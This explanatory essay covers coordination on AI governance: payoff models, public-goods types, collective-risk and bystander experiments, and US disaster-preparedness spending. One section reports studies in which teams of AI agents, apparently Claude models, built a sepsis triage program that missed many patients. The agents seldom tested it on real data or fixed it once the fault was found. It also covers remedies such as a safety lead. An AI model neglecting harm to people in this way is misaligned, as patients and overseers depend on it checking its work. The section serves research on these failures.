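# Coordination between institutions on AI governance: when it works and why prevention is harder

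## Two kinds of coordination and why the second is harder

Institutions coordinate when they adjust their decisions to one another to achieve something none of them would achieve alone. They may be companies, regulators, ministries or whole governments. Usually no one has the power to give all of them orders, or whoever has that power does not use it. The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. The main parties are the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models), the agencies that oversee them, and the governments behind those agencies.

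Institutions coordinate easily on some issues and hardly at all on others. One tradition in political science attributes this to the issues themselves. Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, summarised its central claim that trade, finance, arms control and the environment may have different "strategic structures", which affect how well states can cooperate with no government over them. Two structures matter most for AI governance. In mutually beneficial coordination, such as adopting a common format for fault reports, each party gains soon and visibly, so none wants to leave once they have agreed. In preventive coordination, such as a joint promise to hold back new products for extra months of testing, each party gives something up now to reduce the chance or size of a later shared harm.

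### An agreement that enforces itself

Suppose two firms must each pick one of two formats for reporting faults in their software. If they pick the same one, each can read the other's reports, which is worth 5 to each. If they pick differently, both get 0. If each tosses a coin to choose, they will match half the time, so each can expect 2.5 on average. If they agree on a format in a single phone call, each gets 5. No one needs to monitor or enforce the agreement, because a firm that switched formats on its own would drop from 5 to 0.

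The economist Scott Barrett collected real cases of this kind in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Gibraltar moved its traffic to the right in 1929 to reduce accidents on the route to and from Spain, and Sweden switched in 1967 for the same reason, though no treaty required either to do so. Civil aviation needs more organisation because pilots and air traffic controllers must share a language. A United Nations agency sets the rules, but pilots have no wish to break them in secret.

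The first kind of coordination can still be difficult. Parties can settle on a poor standard and stay with it because nobody gains by changing alone, as typists arguably have with the QWERTY keyboard. They can also disagree about which standard to choose. If one format were worth 6 to the first firm and 4 to the second, and the other format were worth 4 to the first and 6 to the second, the firms would argue over which to use, though each would rather accept the other's choice than fail to match. Barrett adds that some parties may prefer to have different standards. He says Europe and North America ended up with separate television standards because a separate standard brings less competition, though also a smaller market. Bargaining can therefore delay or prevent an agreement of this kind, but the parties need not fear that someone will sign and then secretly cheat.

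### Five firms and one accident

Now suppose five firms in the same industry can each take a precaution that costs 10, such as an extra round of testing. Each firm's precaution lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points, and an accident would cost each of the five firms 200 in lost customers and new regulation. A firm that acts alone spends 10 to lower its own expected loss by 4 (2% of 200). If all five act, the chance of an accident falls by ten percentage points, and each firm spends 10 to lower its expected loss by 20.

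The table gives one firm's net gain, measured against the situation in which nobody does anything.

| Other firms that take the precaution | Net gain if this firm takes it too | Net gain if this firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

In every row, the firm is better off by 6 if it does nothing. But if all five firms do nothing, they get 0 each, when they could have had 10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all cooperated. The firm that collects 16 in the last row is free riding, which means it benefits from the protection the others provide without contributing.

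Lower risk is here what economists call a public good. One firm's benefit from it does not reduce the benefit to others, and nobody can exclude a firm that has not contributed. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that markets may supply too little safety because a company bears the costs of its safety measures itself but cannot capture all the benefits.

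A conditional commitment, a promise to act that holds only if others act, can get all five firms to sign a contract, but it doesn't ensure that they keep to it. If the agreement takes effect only when all five have signed, a firm that refuses gets 0 and a firm that signs gets 10, so every firm signs. Afterwards, each firm can still defect. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, with no authority over the players, Barrett (1999) wrote, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". Repeated dealings help because the parties can threaten to stop cooperating with a defector, but the threat has to be believable. If one firm leaves, the remaining four could punish it by dropping their own precautions, but each of their payoffs would then fall from 6 to 0. They would rather keep their precautions, and the firm that left can work this out in advance.

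An agreement among only three firms is more stable, and each member nets 2. If one left, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. But the two firms outside the agreement collect 12 each. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett makes the general point that as more parties supply a good, punishing a defector hurts the punishers more, so the threat becomes less credible. His example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, which other countries implemented after the United States declined to join.

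Having more actors can also weaken each one's incentive to contribute. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, Dasdan (2026) notes in the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the pull to defect grows with the number of actors when the total harm is fixed and each bears only a share of it. If ten firms rather than five split the total loss of 1,000, a precaution that costs a firm 10 returns 2 to that firm instead of 4. This result depends on the total loss being fixed. If each additional firm would also lose 200 in an accident, the return to a single firm stays at 4 however many firms there are.

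The five firms have so far had no reason to fear falling behind one another, but AI companies plainly have one. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three laboratories in the period when AI takes over AI research. Each laboratory takes into account only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, the racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months, while a rule binding all of them would stretch it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an input from a published scenario, not an estimate of real risk, so the more useful result is how much each cause contributes to the gap in risk. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap and the uncounted hazard for the rest, averaged over the two orders in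 which the causes can be removed. At a starting risk of 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. Rivalry may thus matter as much as free riding, or more, though which game best describes the actual race is disputed.

Competition does not always reduce safety, either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain with one provider of a language model and several firms that build products on it. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The provider, however, might invest too little, because others kept part of the gain.

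### When everyone is needed

Suppose instead that the five firms' precautions do nothing separately, and the risk falls by ten points only if all five act. This could happen if an attacker needs just one unguarded entrance. A firm whose four rivals have all acted can then spend 10 to get a reduction worth 20. It cannot free-ride, because the reduction doesn't happen if it holds back. But if even one rival has failed to act, the 10 is wasted.

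The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate only if it expects the others to. Universal precaution and universal neglect are now both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. A firm should act if it thinks the chance that all four others will act is above one half. If the firms decide independently, each of those four must be about 84% likely to act for the chance to reach one half. In an industry of twenty with the same costs and benefits, the figure is 96%. Experimenters have since tested how groups of people respond to thresholds like this one, with real money at stake.

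Preferences, like technology, can turn the dilemma into a coordination problem. *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, describes nations that would rather do their part on climate change if a majority of the others commit. These nations are less tempted to defect from a working agreement, and the problem they face has several possible outcomes, some of which everyone prefers.

### Total effort, weakest link, best effort, restraint

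Whether five precautions each add protection or all fail if one does depends on the hazard. Barrett based a classification on differences of this kind, which he set out in the 2006 chapter and in a book the following year, *Why Cooperate?*.

For some goods, only the total effort matters. A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same damage wherever it comes from, so each country's cut adds to the total, and each country is tempted to leave the cutting to others. The first five-firm game has this form. Without an agreement, countries will usually make the first reductions, which cost almost nothing, but stop well short of what would be best for all. Worse, one country's effort can reduce another's when polluting industries move to places with looser rules.

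Other goods depend on the weakest contributor. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* repeats the economist Jack Hirshleifer's classic 1983 example of an island ringed by dykes, where the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected. Eradicating a disease is like this, because a single country where it survives can reinfect the rest.

For a third group of goods, a single best effort is enough. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded research on both of the main polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. According to Barrett, such a good will probably be supplied if the party that gains most from it gains more than the good costs, and free riders do no harm. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that great powers could supply some AI safety measures out of self-interest, whatever others do, but warn that powers acting separately may also speed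 up a race.

Mutual restraint, finally, requires each party to refrain from something. Barrett's example is the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each country might prefer to keep using some of them while all the others gave them up, which is another prisoner's dilemma. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 nevertheless succeeded, and almost 100 chemicals are being phased out. Barrett argues that the treaty changed the payoffs by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it and, from 1990, by paying developing countries the extra costs of complying. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, found this explanation plausible but incomplete. Cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals existed, whereas clean energy was expensive, so negotiators may have been able to write a strict treaty on ozone precisely because compliance cost little. This is a serious objection to copying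 Montreal's design in a field where restraint is costly.

Barrett shows that a weakest-link good such as smallpox eradication can involve either of two games. If the last infected country gains enough from eliminating the disease to cover its costs, eradication is a matter of coordination. If that country would lose by it, although the world as a whole would gain, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma and somebody has to pay or compel the country to act. Barrett judged that coordination should have been enough for smallpox, with financial help for poor countries that lacked the means. Eradicating the disease cost about 100 million dollars more in total than controlling it would have, and the benefit was about 1.35 billion dollars a year. Even with these favourable incentives, voluntary contributions were meagre and the programme nearly failed.

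When prevention is a weakest-link good, countries can also shift money away from it. Barrett's example is defence against the deliberate release of a pathogen. Each country receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own preventive work and cannot count on every other country to do the same. He therefore expected countries to spend less on stopping an attack and more on limiting its damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines, which protect the country that buys them whatever its neighbours do.

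### Why successful prevention is hard to see

So far we have assumed that the firms know exactly how much a precaution achieves. In practice they have to infer it from experience, which provides very little evidence when accidents are rare.

Suppose an industry has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, and a set of precautions would halve it to 5%. The chance of five accident-free years in a row is 59% without the precautions (0.9⁵) and 77% with them (0.95⁵), so a clean record is more likely than not either way. If someone starts out thinking the precautions are equally likely to work or do nothing, five clean years should raise their estimate that the precautions work from 50% to 57%.

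Waiting longer is of little help. It would take 43 accident-free years for the record to be ten times as probable under the lower risk as under the higher one, and even at the lower risk, the probability of a run that long is just 11%. Meanwhile, the precaution costs money every year, and the expense appears in the accounts. Managers can cite the same clean record to argue for keeping the precaution or for dropping it because the danger was exaggerated. Two firms that have agreed on a reporting format avoid this dispute because each can see within days whether it can read the other's files.

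One response is to count near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. They are more frequent than accidents and provide information about risk without the damage, but only if witnesses report them. This raises the original difficulty again, because a firm that reports its own near misses bears the embarrassment, while the whole industry learns from them.

### The problem of many hands

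After an accident, people know that prevention failed but may be unable to establish whose failure it was. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He still held that individuals can answer for their own contributions, and he rejected the habit of blaming either whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

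The problem is worst under shared accountability, where several bodies each hold part of the responsibility for an outcome. Unlike a free rider, who knows the work needs doing and leaves it to others, a body in this position may be willing to do the work but sincerely believe it is someone else's job. Better incentives alone will not fix that, because someone has to assign the work.

When many firms contribute to a risk, accidents are also harder to trace to any one of them, which weakens liability and therefore the incentive to take precautions. In the first version of the five-firm example, each precaution lowers the risk by two points. Suppose a court makes a firm pay the other four firms' losses, 800 in all, whenever it can trace an accident to that firm's missing precaution. If tracing always succeeds, skipping the precaution costs the firm an expected 2% of 1,000, or 20, so it is better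 off spending 10 on the precaution. If tracing never succeeds, skipping costs it only 4, as before. The firm is better off skipping the precaution if the court can trace fewer than three in eight of these accidents.

Harms from AI may well be traced to the responsible company only rarely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace among the reasons private firms have less incentive to invest in safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of declining trust in online sources, to which many AI systems might contribute and for which no single company could easily be held liable. It adds that a disaster could be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, in which case victims would not be fully compensated even if the harm were traced perfectly.

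### Five conditions for cooperation between AI companies

Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, asked when AI companies would develop their systems responsibly despite the pressure to be first. They use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety on the understanding that others will do the same. Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete over everything else.

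Their argument starts from a table of payoffs for two companies. Let *a* be what a company gets if both cooperate, *b* what it gets if it cooperates and the other does not, *c* what it gets if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* what it gets if both defect. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other's cooperating. Then it is rational for the company to cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

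Each of the five quantities gives one condition. Most of the examples in the table below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion piece.

| Condition | What makes cooperation likelier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher *p*: the company expects others to cooperate | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | A higher *a*: mutual cooperation is worth more | Fraud and risk specialists from different firms meet to compare methods |
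| Low exposure | A higher *b*: cooperating alone costs less | Makers of electronics for the EU had to give up lead solder, and lost little if a rival broke the rule |
| Low advantage | A lower *c*: exploiting others' cooperation gains less | A USB connector that departs from the standard fits almost nothing |
| Shared downside | A lower *d*: mutual defection is worse for everyone | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate |

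The five-firm numbers illustrate how the conditions interact. If the other four firms either all act or all fail to act, the prisoner's dilemma has *a* = 10, *b* = −6, *c* = 16 and *d* = 0. The left side of the inequality is then 16*p* − 6 and the right side is 16*p*, so the inequality fails for every value of *p*. Even a firm that trusts its rivals completely is better off defecting. In the assurance game, *a* is 10, *b* is −10, and *c* and *d* are both 0, so cooperation is rational once *p* exceeds one half. Trust therefore leads to cooperation only where the payoffs already come close to favouring it. Otherwise, the payoffs have to change first. A fine of 7 on any firm that skips the precaution would be enough, because it lowers both *c* and *d* by more than the 6 that a defector saves.

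Askell and colleagues draw a similar lesson from other industries. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally keep lowering their safety standards to get there first. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive for the firms that cause them. In 2019, AI companies faced weaker versions of all these pressures. Close competition increases the risk, because a company that is only slightly ahead has more to gain from neglecting safety and more reason to suspect its nearest rival of doing so.

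The paper acknowledges several simplifications. Real companies cooperate by degrees, may neglect safety without deciding to, and often cannot tell whether a rival has kept its word. The analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which is not true in some markets. But the table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it describes a single encounter, and companies that meet repeatedly can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad.

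The five conditions are best read as hypotheses, since they come from a payoff table and not from a record of agreements that held or collapsed. They predict that companies should readily warn each other about a common attacker, because a warning takes little effort and a rival that stays silent does the sender little harm. The same companies should find it very hard to delay a product together, because any company that releases early may take the market. An agreement would count against the theory if it lasted even though one member could have gained a great deal by leaving and faced no outside penalty. Testing the theory is difficult because payoffs and trust can't be observed directly, so almost any failure can be explained afterwards by low trust and almost any success by shared upside. A fair test has to use evidence other than the outcome to establish what each party stood to gain or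 lose.

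## Experiments on shared losses and shared responsibility

In games played for money, experimenters know what each player stands to gain or lose because they set the payoffs. Economists and biologists have used such games to study groups that must pay together to avoid a shared loss. Social psychologists have staged emergencies to see what people do when several of them could help.

### A joint target and a threatened loss

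The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) reuses the design and describes its rules. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they did not pay in. If it falls short, a random draw determines whether they lose that money too. Milinski's team told ten groups that the risk of this loss was 90%, ten that it was 50% and ten that it was 10%.

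An equal share of the target is €20 per player, or €2 a round. The table compares what a player keeps if everyone pays that share with what a player can expect to keep if nobody pays anything.

| Risk of loss if the group misses the target | Kept if all pay an equal share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
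| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, players could expect to end up with less money if they paid, so the groups that refused did not fail to cooperate in a meaningful sense. At 50%, players could expect the same amount whether or not they paid. Only the 90% groups faced a loss clearly worth preventing, and half of them missed the target, although success would have left each player with five times as much. Players could see one another's contributions but could not discuss them, and when some gave little in the early rounds, the others had to trust each other to make up the shortfall.

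The three risk levels also show how much cooperation depends on agreement about the danger. A player who believes the risk is 90% may pay while one who believes it is 10% refuses, and both can be reasoning correctly.

### Unknown losses and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, separated two things that negotiators may not know, which are how bad a disaster would be and how much effort it would take to avoid it. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, from a budget of €11. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost a further sum. Players also had an extra €20 that they could not spend on chips, which ensured that nobody finished with a net loss.

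Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these announcements, but nobody had to honour them. In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips and the loss was €15. In other versions, the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips) or both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel picked the unknown numbers after the players had bought their chips.

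When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, including all ten that did not know how large the loss would be. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player had contributed far less than pledged. When the players did not know the threshold, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Four of them had bought enough chips to have some chance of avoiding it, 20% at best, but all four lost on the spin of the wheel.

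The prices explain the difference. Suppose the group needs 150 chips and nine players have bought 15 each. The tenth player can complete the total by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for €6. Buying none would save €5.25 (the €6 minus €0.75 in lost chip income) but trigger a loss of €15, so the player buys. If the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the player still buys, because even the smallest possible loss is almost twice the saving.

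If the threshold can instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, no player's chips are decisive any more. Once the group has 100 chips, each additional one lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player (1% of €15). With the €0.05 of chip income, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the player who paid €1 for it. The ten players together gain €2 from that chip, so the group would do best to buy all 200, but no self-interested player will buy even one expensive chip. Uncertainty about the threshold has therefore turned a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Without expensive chips the group cannot get past 100, so cheap chips don't reduce the risk either, and each costs its buyer twice what it pays back. If everyone reasons this way, nobody buys any chips and each player ends up €4 below zero, a debt that comes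 out of the €20. If everyone had bought 20 chips, each would have finished with €10.

The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. If the threshold lies in a range *W* chips wide, each chip bought within that range reduces its buyer's expected loss by 15/*W* euros. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after subtracting the income it earns its buyer, so it is worth buying only if 15/*W* is at least 0.95, which means the range can be no wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges of 10, 20 and 30 chips centred on 150. The table combines these groups with those from 2012.

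| Threshold (chips) | Loss | Mean chips bought by a group | Groups certain to be safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

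The six groups in the 145–155 version that were not certain to be safe still had a 30% to 80% chance of escape. With a range of 140–160, no group had any chance, because even the most generous one bought only 139 chips, one short of the bottom of the range. An expensive chip in this version cost €1 and returned €0.80 to its buyer, who therefore gave up only 20 cents to benefit the other nine players. The theory predicts that self-interested players will buy nothing here, but the students were more generous.

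Players who faced the widest range of possible thresholds pledged more on average than players who knew the threshold (15.8 chips against 14.7), but contributed about half as much (7.7 against 15.1). In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had faced wide ranges said they had mainly used their proposals and pledges to get others to contribute. Players who knew the threshold trusted each other more. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to the payoffs, since each player could see that the others had good reason to keep their word.

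Doubts about the loss can still discourage people from contributing. In the Magdeburg games, the loss was never below €10, so contributing was worthwhile at every possible value. But Milinski's players did not know whether there would be a loss at all, and they stopped paying when it was unlikely. AI companies and governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody can say how much testing or restraint would be enough to prevent one.

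### Repetition, talk and penalties

The Magdeburg students played for real only once, whereas institutions deal with each other for years. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used Milinski's ten-round format with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Players in groups of six had $40 each and would lose 90% of what they had left if their group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. All groups made proposals and pledges in rounds 1 and 6, and saw each member's contribution after every round.

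Groups that knew the threshold gave $119 on average and had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. Groups that did not know it gave $101 and had a 42% chance. Repetition may explain much of the gap between 42% and the roughly zero chance in Magdeburg, but part of it comes from the design. The Australian threshold could be as low as zero, so every dollar reduced the risk of loss, while the first 100 chips in Magdeburg did not reduce it at all.

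The size of the contributions is a better sign of cooperation. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a group with an unknown threshold would maximise its joint earnings by giving about $107, and that purely self-interested players would give about $11. These groups gave $101, so they were cooperating almost as well as they could have, although their contributions declined over the rounds. They were still more likely than not to suffer a disaster, because full protection against a threshold that might be as high as $240 would have cost more than it was worth. A group that suffers a disaster has therefore not necessarily failed to cooperate.

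Halfway through the game, some of the groups learned that the range had narrowed. When it narrowed to $84–$156, their chance of escape was no better (38%). When it narrowed to $108–$132, the chance rose to 61%, though with only ten groups in each condition this could be luck. Only two of those ten groups gave the $132 needed to guarantee escape, which was $2 more per player than an equal share of $120. If the same holds for other hazards, better measurement of a danger will encourage joint action only when the measurement is quite precise.

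Talk helps most when players already want the same outcome. In an earlier game that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, software made three players contribute the maximum for three rounds and three others contribute nothing. When the players could then choose for themselves, the groups stayed in that pattern. Many more groups reached the threshold when players could make pledges, because those who had kept their money could signal that they would make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) also reports better results with communication, although genuine free riders ignored it. Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed other experiments and concluded that talk works much less reliably when each player gains by defecting. In those games, it works best when a small group meets face to face or when the players can also punish each other.

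Neither the Magdeburg nor the Australian players could punish anyone. In the 2012 game, a fine of €1 for every chip a player failed to buy would have made it rational to buy all 20, whatever the others did, because even an expensive chip never cost its buyer more than €0.95 net. Someone would have had to check what each player had bought and collect the fines. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend building penalties into treaties, such as the trade restrictions that protected the ozone agreement.

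### From students to organisations

The reasoning in these games should carry over to organisations better than the success rates do. The Magdeburg instructions never mentioned climate change, so the results do not depend on students' views on it. The reason to withhold an expensive chip is that its buyer pays the full cost and receives a tenth of the benefit. The same would be true if the chip were a three-month delay costing a company hundreds of millions of dollars.

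However, companies may be less generous than the students, who gave up a few cents per chip for strangers. Managers who spent heavily to protect their competitors would have to justify the spending to shareholders. The games also had no prize for finishing first, and in the Magdeburg games every player had the same budget and faced the same loss. A laboratory that expects to win a race, or to suffer less than others from an accident, has less reason to contribute than these students had.

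On the other hand, organisations can change the rules of the game, which students in these experiments cannot. Their lawyers can turn a pledge into a contract with penalties, or advise against signing it. They can pay inspectors out of a standing budget. A company that breaks its word this year may also need the others' help next year, and ten rounds with the same five strangers only weakly reproduce that dependence.

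Organisations also act through representatives, who may not resemble the people they act for. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, had players elect people to play a collective-risk game on their behalf. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who held back contributions and left fairer representatives to make up most of the shortfall. Everyone gained from avoiding the loss, but the selfish representatives and their groups gained the most. Tough negotiators therefore do not necessarily prevent an agreement, but they can shift its burden onto others.

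The Magdeburg students knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but real institutions rarely know the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) summarises research on groups that did not know the odds. Some experimenters found that these groups did worse than groups that did, and others found no significant difference.

### Bystanders

All these players knew that it was up to them to act. When accountability is shared, that may be unclear. In 1964, the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments as a man murdered Kitty Genovese, and that none had called the police. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the explanation, because of what they called diffusion of responsibility. A lone witness bears all the responsibility for helping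 and all the blame for not helping, while a witness who knows that others are present bears only a share of each and can suppose that someone else has already acted.

To test the idea, they put students in separate rooms to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. One speaker, actually a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. The students could not hear how anyone else was reacting. Some believed they were the only listener, while others believed one or four other people were also listening.

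| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Students tested | Reported before the victim's voice cut off | Mean time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 1 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 4 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Those who did nothing were still concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students who believed that others were listening said that this had not affected what they did, but the comparison between groups shows that it had. Organisations' own accounts of why they failed to act may be no more reliable.

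If five people each have a 31% chance of reporting the seizure and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. The chance is 85% with a single witness and 86% with a pair. By the end of the seizure, then, the victim was about as likely to get help from five hesitant bystanders as from one who felt fully responsible. But the group was slower to help. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about a 50% chance of having helped, and a group of five had almost none. The result would be far worse for a weakest-link good, which requires everyone to act, because five people who each act 31% of the time will all act only about 0.3% of the time.

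The percentages are rough because two of the three conditions had only 13 students each, but later experiments mostly found an effect in the same direction. Barleben and O’Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida of 56 comparisons between people alone and people in groups. People alone helped more often in 48 of the comparisons. About 75% helped when alone, against fewer than 53% in groups. The Genovese story is less well supported, since it is unclear whether any neighbours heard her and failed to alert the police.

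*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a larger meta-analysis, compared dangerous and non-dangerous emergencies. Two later papers describe its results differently. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026) reports that the presence of other bystanders had less effect when the situation seemed dangerous, when the attacker was present and when helping carried a physical risk. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and sometimes reverses. On either account, people seem to hesitate less when it is obvious that something is seriously wrong.

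Philpot, Liebst and colleagues have since examined security camera footage of real public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. *Would I be Helped?* reports that at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten incidents. According to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019), three or four typically did. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025) adds that larger groups of bystanders, acting together, were better at calming a conflict.

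The footage contradicts the popular belief that crowds stand and watch, but it is compatible with the results of Darley and Latané, who measured the chance that a given individual helps. If ten people are present and each independently has a 21% chance of stepping in, somebody will do so about nine times in ten. The people on camera could also see each other and tell whether anyone had acted yet, unlike the students, who were in separate rooms.

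Most shared hazards in AI governance resemble the intercom experiment more than a street fight, because warning signs are ambiguous and a regulator often cannot see whether another agency or a company has already dealt with a problem.

### Teams of AI agents

Some recent experiments on diffusion of responsibility study AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, instead of people. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. All of their subjects were agents running on Anthropic's Claude models, so their results are not direct evidence about people or institutions.

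In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this task if missed. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal required treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient on average.

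Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message each other. For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

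Another Claude model then read the transcripts. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

The gap did not close when every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, when the agents reviewed each other's work, or when coders had to take their concerns to the manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well on three models and unevenly on the other two. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm, and apparently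 worked by making each coder more cautious in its own part of the program.

Diffusion of responsibility explains less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. The gap ranged from 3 to 17 points and was smallest for Mythos Preview. Failures to test, discover and fix consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, and teams of one older model scored higher on ethics than a single agent once they had an independent ethics lead.

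The agents may also have failed to act for different reasons than human bystanders do. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and each coder's instructions covered one part of the program, so an agent that ignored a fault elsewhere may just have been staying within its assignment. Employees and agencies with narrow mandates can behave the same way, so the success of a safety lead with wide authority is a plausible lesson for a company or a government. This lesson is harder to apply between companies. The agents shared a goal and a manager who could appoint the lead, but rival developers have no common manager, and each has commercial reasons to refuse a lead who could alter its products.

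## Disaster preparedness in the United States and Hurricane Katrina

Unlike rival companies, governments can pay for prevention out of taxes, and a president or governor can order agencies to work together. But the officials who decide how much to spend on protection against floods, fires and earthquakes have to win elections. If voters reward help after a disaster and ignore protection before one, these officials have to find the money for protection but get no credit for it.

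### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by matching the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties, with records of disaster damage and federal spending. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood control and hurricane planning. In an average year from 1985 to 2004, disasters caused $16.5 billion in damage, and the federal government spent $3.05 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

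The table shows spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness per dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

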